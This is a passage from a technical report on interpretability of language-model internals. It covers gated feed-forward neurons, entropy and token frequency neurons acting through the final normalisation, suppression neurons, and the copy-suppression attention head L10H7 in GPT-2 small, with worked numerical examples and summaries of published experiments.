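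If $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ both respond to the same direction, doubling the input along that direction roughly quadruples the output. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the enormous values in a few dimensions of Llama 2 7B's residual stream mainly to this effect in a small number of feed-forward layers, which it calls "directional quadratic amplifiers".

A SwiGLU neuron also lets one upstream component gate another. Suppose component A writes along $w_{\text{in}}$ and changes $x_{\text{in}}$ from 0 to −1.5, while component G writes along $w_{\text{gate}}$ and changes $x_{\text{gate}}$ from −4 (G off) to 2 (G on). A then changes the neuron's activation by −2.64 with G on and by 0.11 with G off, so the interaction, as defined in the previous section, is −2.75. Here G is the gating unit, and it acts on A's contribution inside the neuron.

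Negative gate values can affect a model's output even though they let so little through. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In each layer, they chose the roughly 1% of neurons whose $x_{\text{gate}}$ values were distributed least like a bell curve, then set the negative values to zero and left the positive ones unchanged. The models became much worse at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

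As a stricter control, Kong and colleagues clamped many more of the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions, until the model predicted ordinary text as badly as it did after the first intervention. In Llama this took about 35% to 40% of each layer's neurons. Grammar stayed largely intact, but errors on eight other benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and comprehension, rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 when the original 1% were clamped. So the small outputs of nearly closed gates carry information that these models need for grammar. But the experiment changed neurons in every layer at once, so it doesn't identify which later components used that information.

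### Enrichment and depletion neurons

The effect of a gated neuron also depends on how its three weight vectors relate to one another. Suppose that $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ have length 1 and point the same way, and that $c$ is the stream's component in that direction. Leaving normalisation aside, the neuron changes $c$ to

$$\big(1 + \mathrm{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}})\big)\, c$$

With $x_{\text{gate}} = 0.5$, the component grows by 31%. This is an enrichment neuron, which strengthens a direction that is already present. If $w_{\text{out}}$ points the opposite way, the neuron is a depletion neuron, and the same gate value shrinks the component by 31%. When the gate is negative, both effects reverse, so a depletion neuron slightly strengthens the direction it otherwise weakens.

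*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting gated neurons. It builds on Gerstner and Schütze's earlier comparison of input and output weights in 12 models. They measured the cosine of the angle between each pair of a neuron's weight vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite) and sorted the neurons into six classes. The last column gives the counts for OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, and includes neurons that they marked as atypical of their class.

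| Class | Input and output weights | Gate and output weights | Neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | similar | similar or opposite | 260 |
| Conditional enrichment | similar | near perpendicular | 122,347 |
| Depletion | opposite | similar or opposite | 847 |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | near perpendicular | 12,483 |
| Proportional change | near perpendicular | similar or opposite | 23,942 |
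| Orthogonal output | near perpendicular | near perpendicular | 192,377 |

In the conditional classes, the gate responds to something other than the direction that the neuron changes. In a proportional change neuron, the gate instead reads the direction that the neuron writes to, and $x_{\text{in}}$, which reads something else, sets the amount of change. An orthogonal output neuron writes to a direction that neither of its inputs reads.

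In all 12 models, conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers, and the last layers tend towards depletion. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of all neurons fall outside the orthogonal output class. The share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment. Some models also have a band of conditional depletion neurons in later layers. In OLMo-1B, the number of these neurons peaks in layer 9 of 16, at 1,418 of 8,192.

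To explain this, the researchers hypothesize that early-middle layers add concepts related to what the model has already represented (such as Dublin when the text mentions Ireland), while late layers remove attributes that aren't needed to predict the next word. They left the ablation experiments to later work. The class boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary. One neuron with a cosine of 0.41 between gate and output weights counts as conditional enrichment, and another with 0.50 counts as plain enrichment.

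A depletion neuron in OLMo-7B's last layer shows how much a label based on weights can differ from what a neuron does on real text. Its output vector points towards the word "again", and both of its input vectors point away from it. Across about 20 million tokens, Gerstner and Schütze found a positive $x_{\text{gate}}$ with a negative $x_{\text{in}}$ 67.7% of the time, although the similarity of the two input vectors suggests that the signs should usually agree. In those cases the neuron suppresses "again", often where the next word is something like "meanwhile" or "instead". In another 17.3% of cases both values are negative, and the neuron adds a little of the "again" direction. The strongest of these activations often occur where "again" fits, for example after "once". They never exceed 1.58, while the neuron's extremes are 3.48 and −5.12, so a list of its strongest activations would leave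 them out.

Every one of OLMo-7B's 352,256 feed-forward neurons has a built-in gate, so having a gate is not evidence that a neuron controls other components. The gate scales the neuron's own $x_{\text{in}}$, and the result may go straight to the logits without changing how any later component behaves. The two researchers applied strict weight-based criteria for known kinds of downstream control to the same model and found 2 neurons that should change the model's confidence in every word at once and 21 that should switch attention heads off. Such criteria may miss other kinds of control, and finding those requires measuring what changes downstream when a neuron's activation changes.

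## Neurons that change the model's confidence in every word at once

The two neurons that Gerstner and Schütze picked out in OLMo-7B for their likely effect on confidence are entropy neurons, which work much like the invented neuron R. Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities $p_t$ are:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when one token has all the probability and rises as the probabilities even out. An entropy neuron changes $H$ but leaves the tokens ranked in almost the same order, so the model's best guess usually stays the same and only its confidence changes.

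Gurnee and colleagues named these neurons after finding one in a retrained copy of GPT-2 medium. Neuron 23.945 (number 945 in layer 23, counting from zero) had the 15th-largest weights among the model's 98,304 neurons. Training penalised large weights, so weights that stayed large probably did something useful. Yet the neuron's direct effect on the logits was the most uniform of any in the model. It is also in the last layer, with no later heads or neurons to influence, so any indirect effect must come through the final normalisation.

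### A longer vector and smaller logits

An entropy neuron lowers confidence in five steps:

1. The neuron fires and adds a long vector to the residual stream, because its output weights are large.
2. The vector lies almost entirely in directions that the unembedding nearly ignores, so it has almost no direct effect on any logit.
3. The vector is roughly at right angles to the rest of the stream, so the stream becomes longer.
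4. The final normalisation brings the stream back to its standard size, which shrinks the directions that the unembedding does read.
5. All the logits shrink by the same factor, so the gaps between them narrow and the entropy rises.

Suppose the stream has length 10 and the neuron adds an ignored component of length 7.5 at right angles to it. The new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 7.5^2} = 12.5$, so normalisation divides everything by a number 1.25 times as large. If only two tokens compete and their logits differ by 4, the result is:

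| | Neuron off | Neuron on |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream | 10 | 12.5 |
| Gap between the logits | 4 | 3.2 |
| Probability of the top token | 0.982 | 0.961 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Loss if the top token is correct | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Loss if the other token is correct | 4.02 | 3.24 |

Raising the sampling temperature, which divides the logits, from 1 to 1.25 would give the same probabilities. A component that supplied the whole logit gap contributes 4 with the neuron off and 3.2 with it on. The neuron is a gate because it changes that component's contribution, here by an interaction of −0.8.

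The last two rows show why such a neuron might be useful. It raises the loss by about 0.02 when the model is right and lowers it by about 0.78 when the model is wrong. It therefore lowers the average loss if the model is wrong in more than about 2.7% of such cases, which is higher than the 1.8% probability the model gives the other token without the neuron.

Whether the neuron raises or lowers confidence depends on what the stream already contains. If the stream already had a component of −7.5 in the ignored direction, the neuron would cancel it, shrinking the stream from 12.5 to 10 and raising confidence. Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 22.2882, whose output weights point nearly opposite to those of 23.945 (cosine −0.886), lowers entropy.

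Gurnee and colleagues tested both neurons by fixing their activations at a range of values, with 20 random neurons from the last two layers for comparison. Raising the activation of neuron 23.945 sharply increased the normalisation divisor and the entropy but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. In some cases, though, a higher value lowered the entropy, perhaps through the kind of cancellation just described. They also cautioned that forcing a neuron to a fixed value does not establish what it does on ordinary text.

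### Finding entropy neurons from their weights

Researchers use two measures to find these neurons without running the model. Logit variance compares the neuron's output weights with the unembedding's vector for each token, $w_U^{(t)}$:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar} = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{w_U^{(t)} \cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert w_U^{(t)}\rVert \, \lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine between the two vectors, and the variance is over the whole vocabulary. A low variance means the neuron shifts every logit by about the same amount, which barely changes the probabilities.

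The other measure is the share of the neuron's weight norm that lies in the near-null space, the set of directions that the unembedding nearly ignores. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix gives a set of perpendicular directions in the stream and a number for each, its singular value, which measures how strongly that direction affects the logits overall. If the columns of $V_0$ are the directions with the smallest singular values, the share is

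$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w_{\text{out}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert}$$

In GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues found that the singular values drop almost to zero at about the 755th of 768 directions, and they counted the last 12 as the near-null space. The six entropy neurons they studied write almost exclusively to these 12 directions, whereas a random vector would have a $\rho$ of about 0.125.

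The near-null space is surprising because a model with only 768 directions might be expected to use all of them to tell 50,257 tokens apart. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, is partly responsible. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training used dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, and the difference was largest for about the ten smallest values.

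Researchers dispute how completely the unembedding ignores these directions. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) examined the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in ten models. In all ten, a change along those directions altered the most probable token more often than a random change of the same length, possibly because a singular value measures a direction's total effect on the vocabulary, and a direction with a small total effect could still matter for a few tokens that the model often predicts. The cutoff also matters, since 5% of GPT-2 small's directions is 38, about three times as many as Stolfo and colleagues used. A high $\rho$ is therefore a reason to test a neuron, but it doesn't guarantee that the neuron leaves the token ranking unchanged.

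### Freezing the normalisation divisor

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues compared neurons' total and direct effects in GPT-2 small on 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the final divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it removed all but a small fraction of the effect for some of the six entropy neurons.

In other models, they compared each last-layer neuron's $\rho$ with the share of its effect that passes through the divisor, using as few as 7,680 tokens for the larger models. GPT-2 medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B all had neurons that scored high on both. For these neurons, the share was about 80% in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma, where most of their effect on the loss comes from something other than rescaling.

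On ordinary text, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, 11.2378, behaves much like the neuron in the table. Stolfo and colleagues clipped its activation so that it never rose above its mean. Clipping slightly lowered the loss where the model was right, but caused large losses where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation limited the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern.

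### Repeated text

Language models become very confident when a passage repeats, because they can copy the next token from the earlier occurrence. Induction heads do much of this copying. If the text contained "A B" and "A" appears again, an induction head attends to "B" and raises its score as the next token.

To study entropy neurons on repeated text, Stolfo and colleagues built 200-token sequences by repeating 100 tokens of web text. In the second copy, GPT-2 small's loss and entropy both fell sharply, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. The researchers then clipped each neuron's activation to its average from the first copy. Clipping 11.2378 lowered the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron normally makes the model much less certain. Clipping two others, 11.584 and 11.2123, slightly raised the entropy.

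The effect is smaller when text repeats naturally. In 1,000 web texts, each containing a repeated six-token phrase, clipping 11.2378 lowered the entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 11.2870, fires strongly only on the first few repeated tokens. Lower confidence makes sense there, since a second "Mr." may introduce someone other than the Mr. Smith mentioned earlier.

Stolfo and colleagues also tested whether induction heads control these neurons. They forced a head to attend only to the first token, as heads often do when inactive. Doing this to the induction head L5H1 (head 1 in layer 5) reduced the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Restricting two more induction heads as well brought it close to its level in the first copy. Restricting other heads in the same layers, which are also mostly inactive on ordinary text, had little effect.

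A further experiment suggests that the neuron responds mainly to repetition itself and less to which tokens repeat. Replacing L5H1's output with its average over the second copy keeps any general sign of repetition but removes information about particular tokens. This lowered the activation of neuron 11.2378 only from about 9 to about 8. But supplying the same average during the first copy barely raised the neuron's activation. The heads' signal therefore seems necessary but not sufficient, perhaps because a later component also depends on evidence that the current token has appeared before.

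How the induction heads affect the neurons is only partly known. For five of the six neurons, the heads' direct contribution is not especially strong and often has the wrong sign. Feed-forward layers 8 to 10 and another attention head in the last layer contribute more, so they may pass the signal on. In that case, the induction heads would affect these components, which would affect an entropy neuron, which would change the divisor and therefore every logit.

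### Token frequency neurons

A model can also lower its confidence by falling back on how common each word is. Let $P_{\text{freq}}$ be the distribution of tokens in the training text, regardless of context. Stolfo and colleagues measured how far a model's output is from it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{freq}} \,\|\, P_{\text{model}}) = \sum_t P_{\text{freq}}(t) \ln \frac{P_{\text{freq}}(t)}{P_{\text{model}}(t)}$$

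In Pythia 410M, this distance tends to be smaller when entropy is high, so an uncertain model predicts something closer to the plain frequencies.

Token frequency neurons change this distance directly. They shift the logits along $v_{\text{freq}}$, the vector of each token's log frequency minus the average log frequency. A neuron that adds $0.5\, v_{\text{freq}}$ to the logits raises a token's logit by 1.15 relative to that of a token ten times rarer. Unlike a pure change of scale, this can change which token is most likely. In this report's terms, such a neuron is a control unit but not necessarily a gate, and direct logit attribution can detect it because it writes to the logits.

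The test for these neurons resembles the one with the frozen divisor. The researchers ablated neuron $i$, which changed the logits from $l$ to $l^{-i}$, and then restored the component along the frequency direction to its original size:

$$\tilde l^{-i} = l^{-i} + \frac{(l - l^{-i}) \cdot v_{\text{freq}}}{\lVert v_{\text{freq}} \rVert^2}\, v_{\text{freq}}$$

If the loss after this correction is close to the original, the neuron acts mainly through token frequency. In GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B, this direction accounted for about 60% of the effect of the clearest examples. In the Pythia models, ablating such neurons changed the distance from $P_{\text{freq}}$ about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 small, ablating entropy neurons changed this distance much more than ablating token frequency neurons did.

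One of these neurons, 23.417 in Pythia 410M, moves the output closer to the token frequency distribution and lowers confidence when it fires, even though its output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to the model giving common tokens, on average, more probability than their frequency warrants, so moving the output toward the true frequencies means lowering the probability of common tokens. On repeated text, however, clipping this neuron raised the entropy, so there the neuron makes the model more confident. Its effect on confidence evidently depends on which words the model already favours.

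*Emergent Specialization* (2025) later used a similar ablation method on saved training checkpoints and found that a small group of neurons with an unusually strong influence on rare tokens emerges during training. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) reports that such neurons are scattered across their layer and that rare tokens reach them without any special attention pattern. A neuron with a large effect on rare words is not necessarily a token frequency neuron, since it could promote a handful of rare words for some other reason.

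### Removing layer normalisation

If entropy neurons work through the divisor, they should stop working once the divisor is constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced the divisor in each normalisation layer with a fixed average, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model between replacements. Replacing all the divisors at once ruined the model. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies by the same amount but left normalisation in place.

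On filtered test text, the GPT-2 models without normalisation had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best version with normalisation. GPT-2 can therefore predict text almost as well without any neuron that works through the normalisation divisor.

In the model without normalisation, the entropy neurons kept their large weights and their alignment with the near-null space, but ablating the top three together had no measurable effect. The same ablation in the original GPT-2 medium lowered entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%, and the effects in the control model were smaller. This is strong evidence for the mechanism. Large weights, low logit variance and a high $\rho$ are therefore not enough to show that a neuron regulates confidence, since the neurons in the model without normalisation had all three.

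Removing normalisation made GPT-2 medium overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons seems to explain only part of the damage. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three entropy neurons in the GPT-2 small control, its entropy matched that of the version without normalisation, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

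The results for GPT-2 XL, the largest model, fit less well. Its entropy fell only from 2.396 to 2.381 after normalisation was removed, while the entropy of the control model, which kept normalisation, fell further, to 2.358. Baroni and colleagues also report that ablating the top three entropy neurons changed GPT-2 XL's confidence in the opposite direction to the change in the smaller models.

Normalisation may also limit confidence more crudely. It fixes the size of the vector passed to the unembedding, which caps the logits. Without it, GPT-2 XL had losses in the millions on some tokens in three of 10,000 test sequences, all involving tokens or token combinations missing from its fine-tuning data. The cap already prevents errors of that size, so ordinary calibration does not require entropy neurons to prevent them.

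Treating the divisor as constant makes direct logit attribution inaccurate. Across the attention heads of the original GPT-2 small, its estimates differed from the true direct effect, in which the divisor can change, by 49% of that effect's average size. In the model without normalisation, the two were identical.

### Copying from context

Induction heads drive entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, so entropy neurons might also limit how often a model copies from its prompt. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in five models with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can answer with the prompt's claim ("Italy"), the fact it learned in training ("France"), or something else. They selected neurons with low logit variance and high $\rho$, set all of them to their mean values, and checked whether the type of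 answer changed. As a control, they did the same to 100 random sets of last-layer neurons.

The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the type of answer changed. It then shows two kinds of change, each as a percentage of the answers that started in the relevant category. The figures in brackets are the averages for the random sets.

| Model | Any change | From "something else" to the prompt's claim | From the learned fact to the prompt's claim |
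|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt. The totals support a small effect. When these neurons were ablated, the increase in copying ranked at or above the 98th percentile of random ablations in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, and at about the 91st to 93rd in the other two models. But in most of the models, the extra copying came from prompts where the model had originally given neither the learned fact nor the prompt's claim. The ablation made the model switch from a learned fact to the prompt's claim more often than random ablations did only in Mistral and, slightly, in Phi-1.5.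 The evidence that these neurons control whether the model relies on memory or context is therefore weak.

Rescaling alone could not produce even these changes, because the models always chose the token with the highest logit, and dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which one is highest. The exception is that some models' final normalisation adds a learned shift that the divisor does not affect, so rescaling can change the top token when the logits are close. The neurons probably switched these answers through their small direct effects on the logits, in cases where the top tokens were nearly tied.

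Here too, the result depends heavily on the replacement value. In Llama-3-8B, setting the neurons to their medians changed the type of answer on 0.1% of prompts, while setting them to about three standard deviations above their means changed it on 99.5%. Ordinary text probably never drives all of them that high at once, so the second result may be weak evidence of what they normally do.

### Newer and larger models

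Large weights do not reliably identify entropy neurons in newer models. The entropy neurons that Tighidet and colleagues selected in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than the model's other last-layer neurons, so a search restricted to neurons with large weights would probably miss them.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used such a search to investigate why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. It selected the ten neurons with the lowest logit variance from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights. Base and post-trained models shared most of these neurons, with very similar weights, which suggests that entropy neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. However, the results for GPT-2 without normalisation show that neurons can lose their effect even when their weights stay the same. Post-training could also change how strongly the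 neurons fire, which a comparison of output weights would not reveal.

The mechanism can extend beyond single neurons. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found sparse autoencoder features that align with the near-null space. Removing one such feature's direction from the residual stream had a disproportionate effect on entropy, apparently through RMSNorm.

Some newer architectures limit how much a single neuron can do this. Gemma-3 normalises the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the stream, which limits how much any neuron in the layer can contribute. In *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), forcing each of four Gemma-3 neurons to values as extreme as ±80 never raised the cosine between the stream and the neuron's direction above 0.19. Neurons in Llama and Qwen models without this extra normalisation reached about 0.9. The four Gemma-3 neurons were linked to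 refusals, but if the same limit held for an entropy neuron in the last layer, that neuron could shrink the logits by only about 2%, compared with 20% in the worked example. Several neurons acting together might still have a larger effect.

A model's confidence in the next token can differ from the confidence it states in words. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), activations at one position in Gemma accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what the probabilities of the answer's tokens could explain. Entropy neurons might therefore change a model's confidence in each word without changing the confidence it states.

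The ablation experiments on entropy neurons described here used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models have, and measured only single-token predictions or short completions. Whether these neurons matter when a model answers questions or reasons at length is still unknown, as Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers could test this directly by running a large post-trained model on such tasks, clipping the candidate neurons first with the final divisor free to change and then with it frozen, and comparing how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

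## Neurons and attention heads that suppress particular words

Entropy neurons lower a model's confidence in every word. Other neurons, and some attention heads, lower the scores of particular words, such as years or a name that has already appeared. These units write to directions that the unembedding converts into word scores, so their weights often show which words they affect.

### Suppression neurons

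Direct logit attribution, applied to a neuron's output weights, gives one number per token: roughly how much the neuron changes that token's logit when it fires. Gurnee and colleagues classified neurons by how these numbers are distributed over the vocabulary. If $x_t$ is the effect on token $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all tokens, then

$$\text{skew} = \operatorname{mean}_t\left(\frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \operatorname{mean}_t\left(\frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

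Kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie far from all the others. Skew is positive if those tokens lie above the mean and negative if below. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The mean matters little, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities.

Three invented neurons, in a model with 50,000 tokens, show the pattern:

| Type of neuron | Effect on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
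|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 for 350 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.007 | +11.8 | 141 |
| Suppression | −1 for 350 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.007 | −11.8 | 141 |
| Partition | +1 for half the tokens, −1 for the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Real neurons are noisier, but many fit one of these types. In GPT-2 medium, one suppression neuron lowers the scores of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and another lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't.

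The types also occur at different depths. In five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting weights, prediction neurons became steadily more common after the middle of the network, until a sudden shift to suppression neurons near the very end. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which might have produced this pattern, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same results. These results suggest that a model first builds up its candidates for the next word and then sharpens or corrects the distribution. The depletion neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found in the last layers of other models fit this account.

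Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one of those they suppress, which seems to contradict the preceding claim. For example, the neurons that make years less likely tend to fire just before a year.

Gurnee and colleagues' explanation is that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. Suppose that in such contexts a year follows 40% of the time, far more often than in ordinary text, but earlier layers give years a total probability of 60%. A neuron that subtracts 0.81 from the logit of every year lowers the total to 40%. The average loss for predicting whether a year comes next falls from 0.75 to 0.67, even though the neuron makes the prediction worse every time a year does follow.

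The same models contain several prediction neurons and several suppression neurons that act on year tokens. Gurnee and colleagues propose that these neurons make partly independent errors and together give a better estimate than any one of them alone. They base this on the neurons' weights and firing patterns. A direct test would be to ablate all the year-suppressing neurons and check whether the model then predicts years more often than they occur.

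### Neurons that remove the token that triggered them

At each position, the residual stream starts as the embedding of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one, so the current token's identity must lose influence along the way. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found neurons that subtract it, though later layers could also outweigh it with what they add.

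Voita and colleagues studied OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use ReLU, which turns every negative input into zero, so a neuron is either off or has a positive activation. They searched the first half of each network for neurons that detect particular tokens. A neuron qualified if it fired at least 95% of the time that any of a small group of tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Most respond to variants of a single word.

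One neuron in layer 10 of OPT fires on "school", "School", "schools" and similar tokens. Its output weights promote "girl", "boy" and "district", which are plausible next tokens, and most strongly suppress forms of "school". More than 80% of the token-detecting neurons likewise suppress the tokens that activate them. Because OPT uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, a vector that lowers the logit of "school" also cancels part of the embedding that the residual stream started with.

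These neurons remove information that later components could otherwise use, so they might affect much more than one logit. Voita and colleagues inferred the removal from the direction of the neurons' output weights. To learn whether the removal changes what later components do, researchers would have to ablate the neurons and check, for example, whether heads that match repeated words behave differently.

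### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

The best-understood suppressor is an attention head. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, set out to explain what head L10H7 of GPT-2 small does on all kinds of text. For the prompt "All's fair in love and", their account has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", which already appears in the prompt.
2. At the last position, this prediction enters L10H7's query, and the head attends back to "love".
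3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. To see how common it is, they took a large sample of web text and selected the 5% of predictions where the head mattered most, which accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. In 80% of the cases they sampled, all three steps occurred: a word from the context was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head, among the two words the head attended to most, and among the ten words the head lowered most.

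The head's weights support the second and third steps. Let $W_{OV}$ be the matrix that turns the token a head attends to into what it writes, and $W_{QK}$ the matrix that compares queries with keys. McDougall and colleagues calculated two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E) \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U\, W_{QK}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

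$\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$ stands for the tokens' embeddings after the first feed-forward layer, which GPT-2 small relies on more than the raw embeddings.

The left-hand table shows how much each logit changes when the head attends to a given token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of", "the" and "that".

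The right-hand table gives the attention score between a predicted token and each token that might be in the context. For 95.7% of predicted tokens, the highest score is for the predicted token itself. The match was much weaker when McDougall and colleagues built the queries from the embeddings of input tokens, so the head responds specifically to predictions. A head that matches any two similar vectors could also have produced the first result, because the embedding matrix is shared.

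L10H7 often suppresses related words too. If the context contains "prisons", it may suppress "prison" most. In some cases, the word L10H7 attended to was among the ten most suppressed words but not the most suppressed. In about 90% of those cases, the most suppressed word was a variant of the attended word, such as a different form or capitalisation.

### How much of the head's effect this explains

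To test the account as a whole, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They made two changes:

- They kept the head's output only from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages.
- For each token the head attended to, they kept only the part of its output that lowered that same token's logit.

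They then compared this restricted head with a fully mean-ablated one. If $\bar D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions, the share of the head's effect that remains is

$$1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{restricted}}}{\bar D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

| What the restricted head keeps | Share of its effect that remains |
|---|---|
| Output from strongly predicted tokens only | 95.2% |
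| Only the lowering of attended tokens | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions together | 76.9% |

In the 1% of predictions where ablating L10H7 changed the output most, the restricted head kept 88.1% of the effect.

The 76.9% somewhat overstates how well the head is understood. Either restriction alone also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so neither is very strict. The test also keeps the head's original attention pattern, apart from discarding some tokens. When McDougall and colleagues instead recomputed the attention from the predicted tokens' unembedding directions alone, only 25% of the effect remained. This rose to 61% when they allowed for related words and fitted two numbers for every token. So copy suppression seems to be the head's main function, but something besides the prediction of a word also helps to direct its attention.

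L10H7 lowers the model's average loss, mostly through its direct effect on the logits. The restricted head kept 82% of this net benefit. But L10H7 makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better, so gains and losses partly cancel in the average. When McDougall and colleagues measured the absolute change in loss, which avoids this cancellation, the restricted head accounted for only 45% of it.

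### Negative name-mover heads

In the indirect object identification task, where "Mary" is the correct name and "John" the repeated one, GPT-2 small's name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* also identified two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, that attend to "Mary" but lower its score. L10H7's behavior looked like a mistake until it was explained. Path patching the two heads' direct route to the logits increased the model's preference for the correct name.

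These negative name movers behave like name movers with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues calculated each head's output if it attended fully to a name, flipped the sign, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. This was true for 98% of names with the negative name movers, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculated that such heads "hedge" against confident mistakes.

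Copy suppression explains why these heads make a correct answer less likely. The name movers predict a word by copying it from the context, and L10H7 suppresses such predictions whether or not they are right. In this task the copied name is nearly always right, so the head makes the prediction worse, although not by enough to change the model's first choice. On ordinary text, copying is wrong often enough for the head to help on average. L10H7 also had the strongest tendency of any GPT-2 small head to suppress the continuation of a repeated random sequence, so its behaviour isn't specific to names.

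McDougall and colleagues also found that L10H7 raises the entropy of the model's predictions, while most heads lower it. That fits the idea of hedging, but a head's effect in the finished model need not be the reason it developed in training. They offer two other possible reasons. Early heads may copy too readily, so later heads learn to correct them, or the shared embedding matrix may make the model prone to repeating the current word. The shared matrix can't fully explain copy suppression, because a weaker form also appears in Pythia models, which have separate matrices.

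### Gating or subtraction

A late suppression neuron mostly subtracts from the logits of particular words. Few or no components lie between its output and the logits, so it can do little to change what other components contribute, except through its effect on the normalisation divisor.

L10H7 is harder to classify because the amount it subtracts depends on what earlier components predict. Suppose a carrier adds 3 to the logit of "love" and L10H7 responds by subtracting 1. Without the carrier, the head attends elsewhere and doesn't change the logit of "love".

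| | L10H7 working | L10H7 ablated | L10H7's output frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the carrier | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Logit without the carrier | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Carrier's effect | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The carrier's effect is 2 with the head working and 3 without it, so the interaction test gives −1 and L10H7 appears to be a gate. The last column shows that the carrier's effect returns to 3 if a researcher freezes the head's output at −1 in both runs. The carrier therefore still writes its full contribution, but it also triggers the head to cancel part of it.

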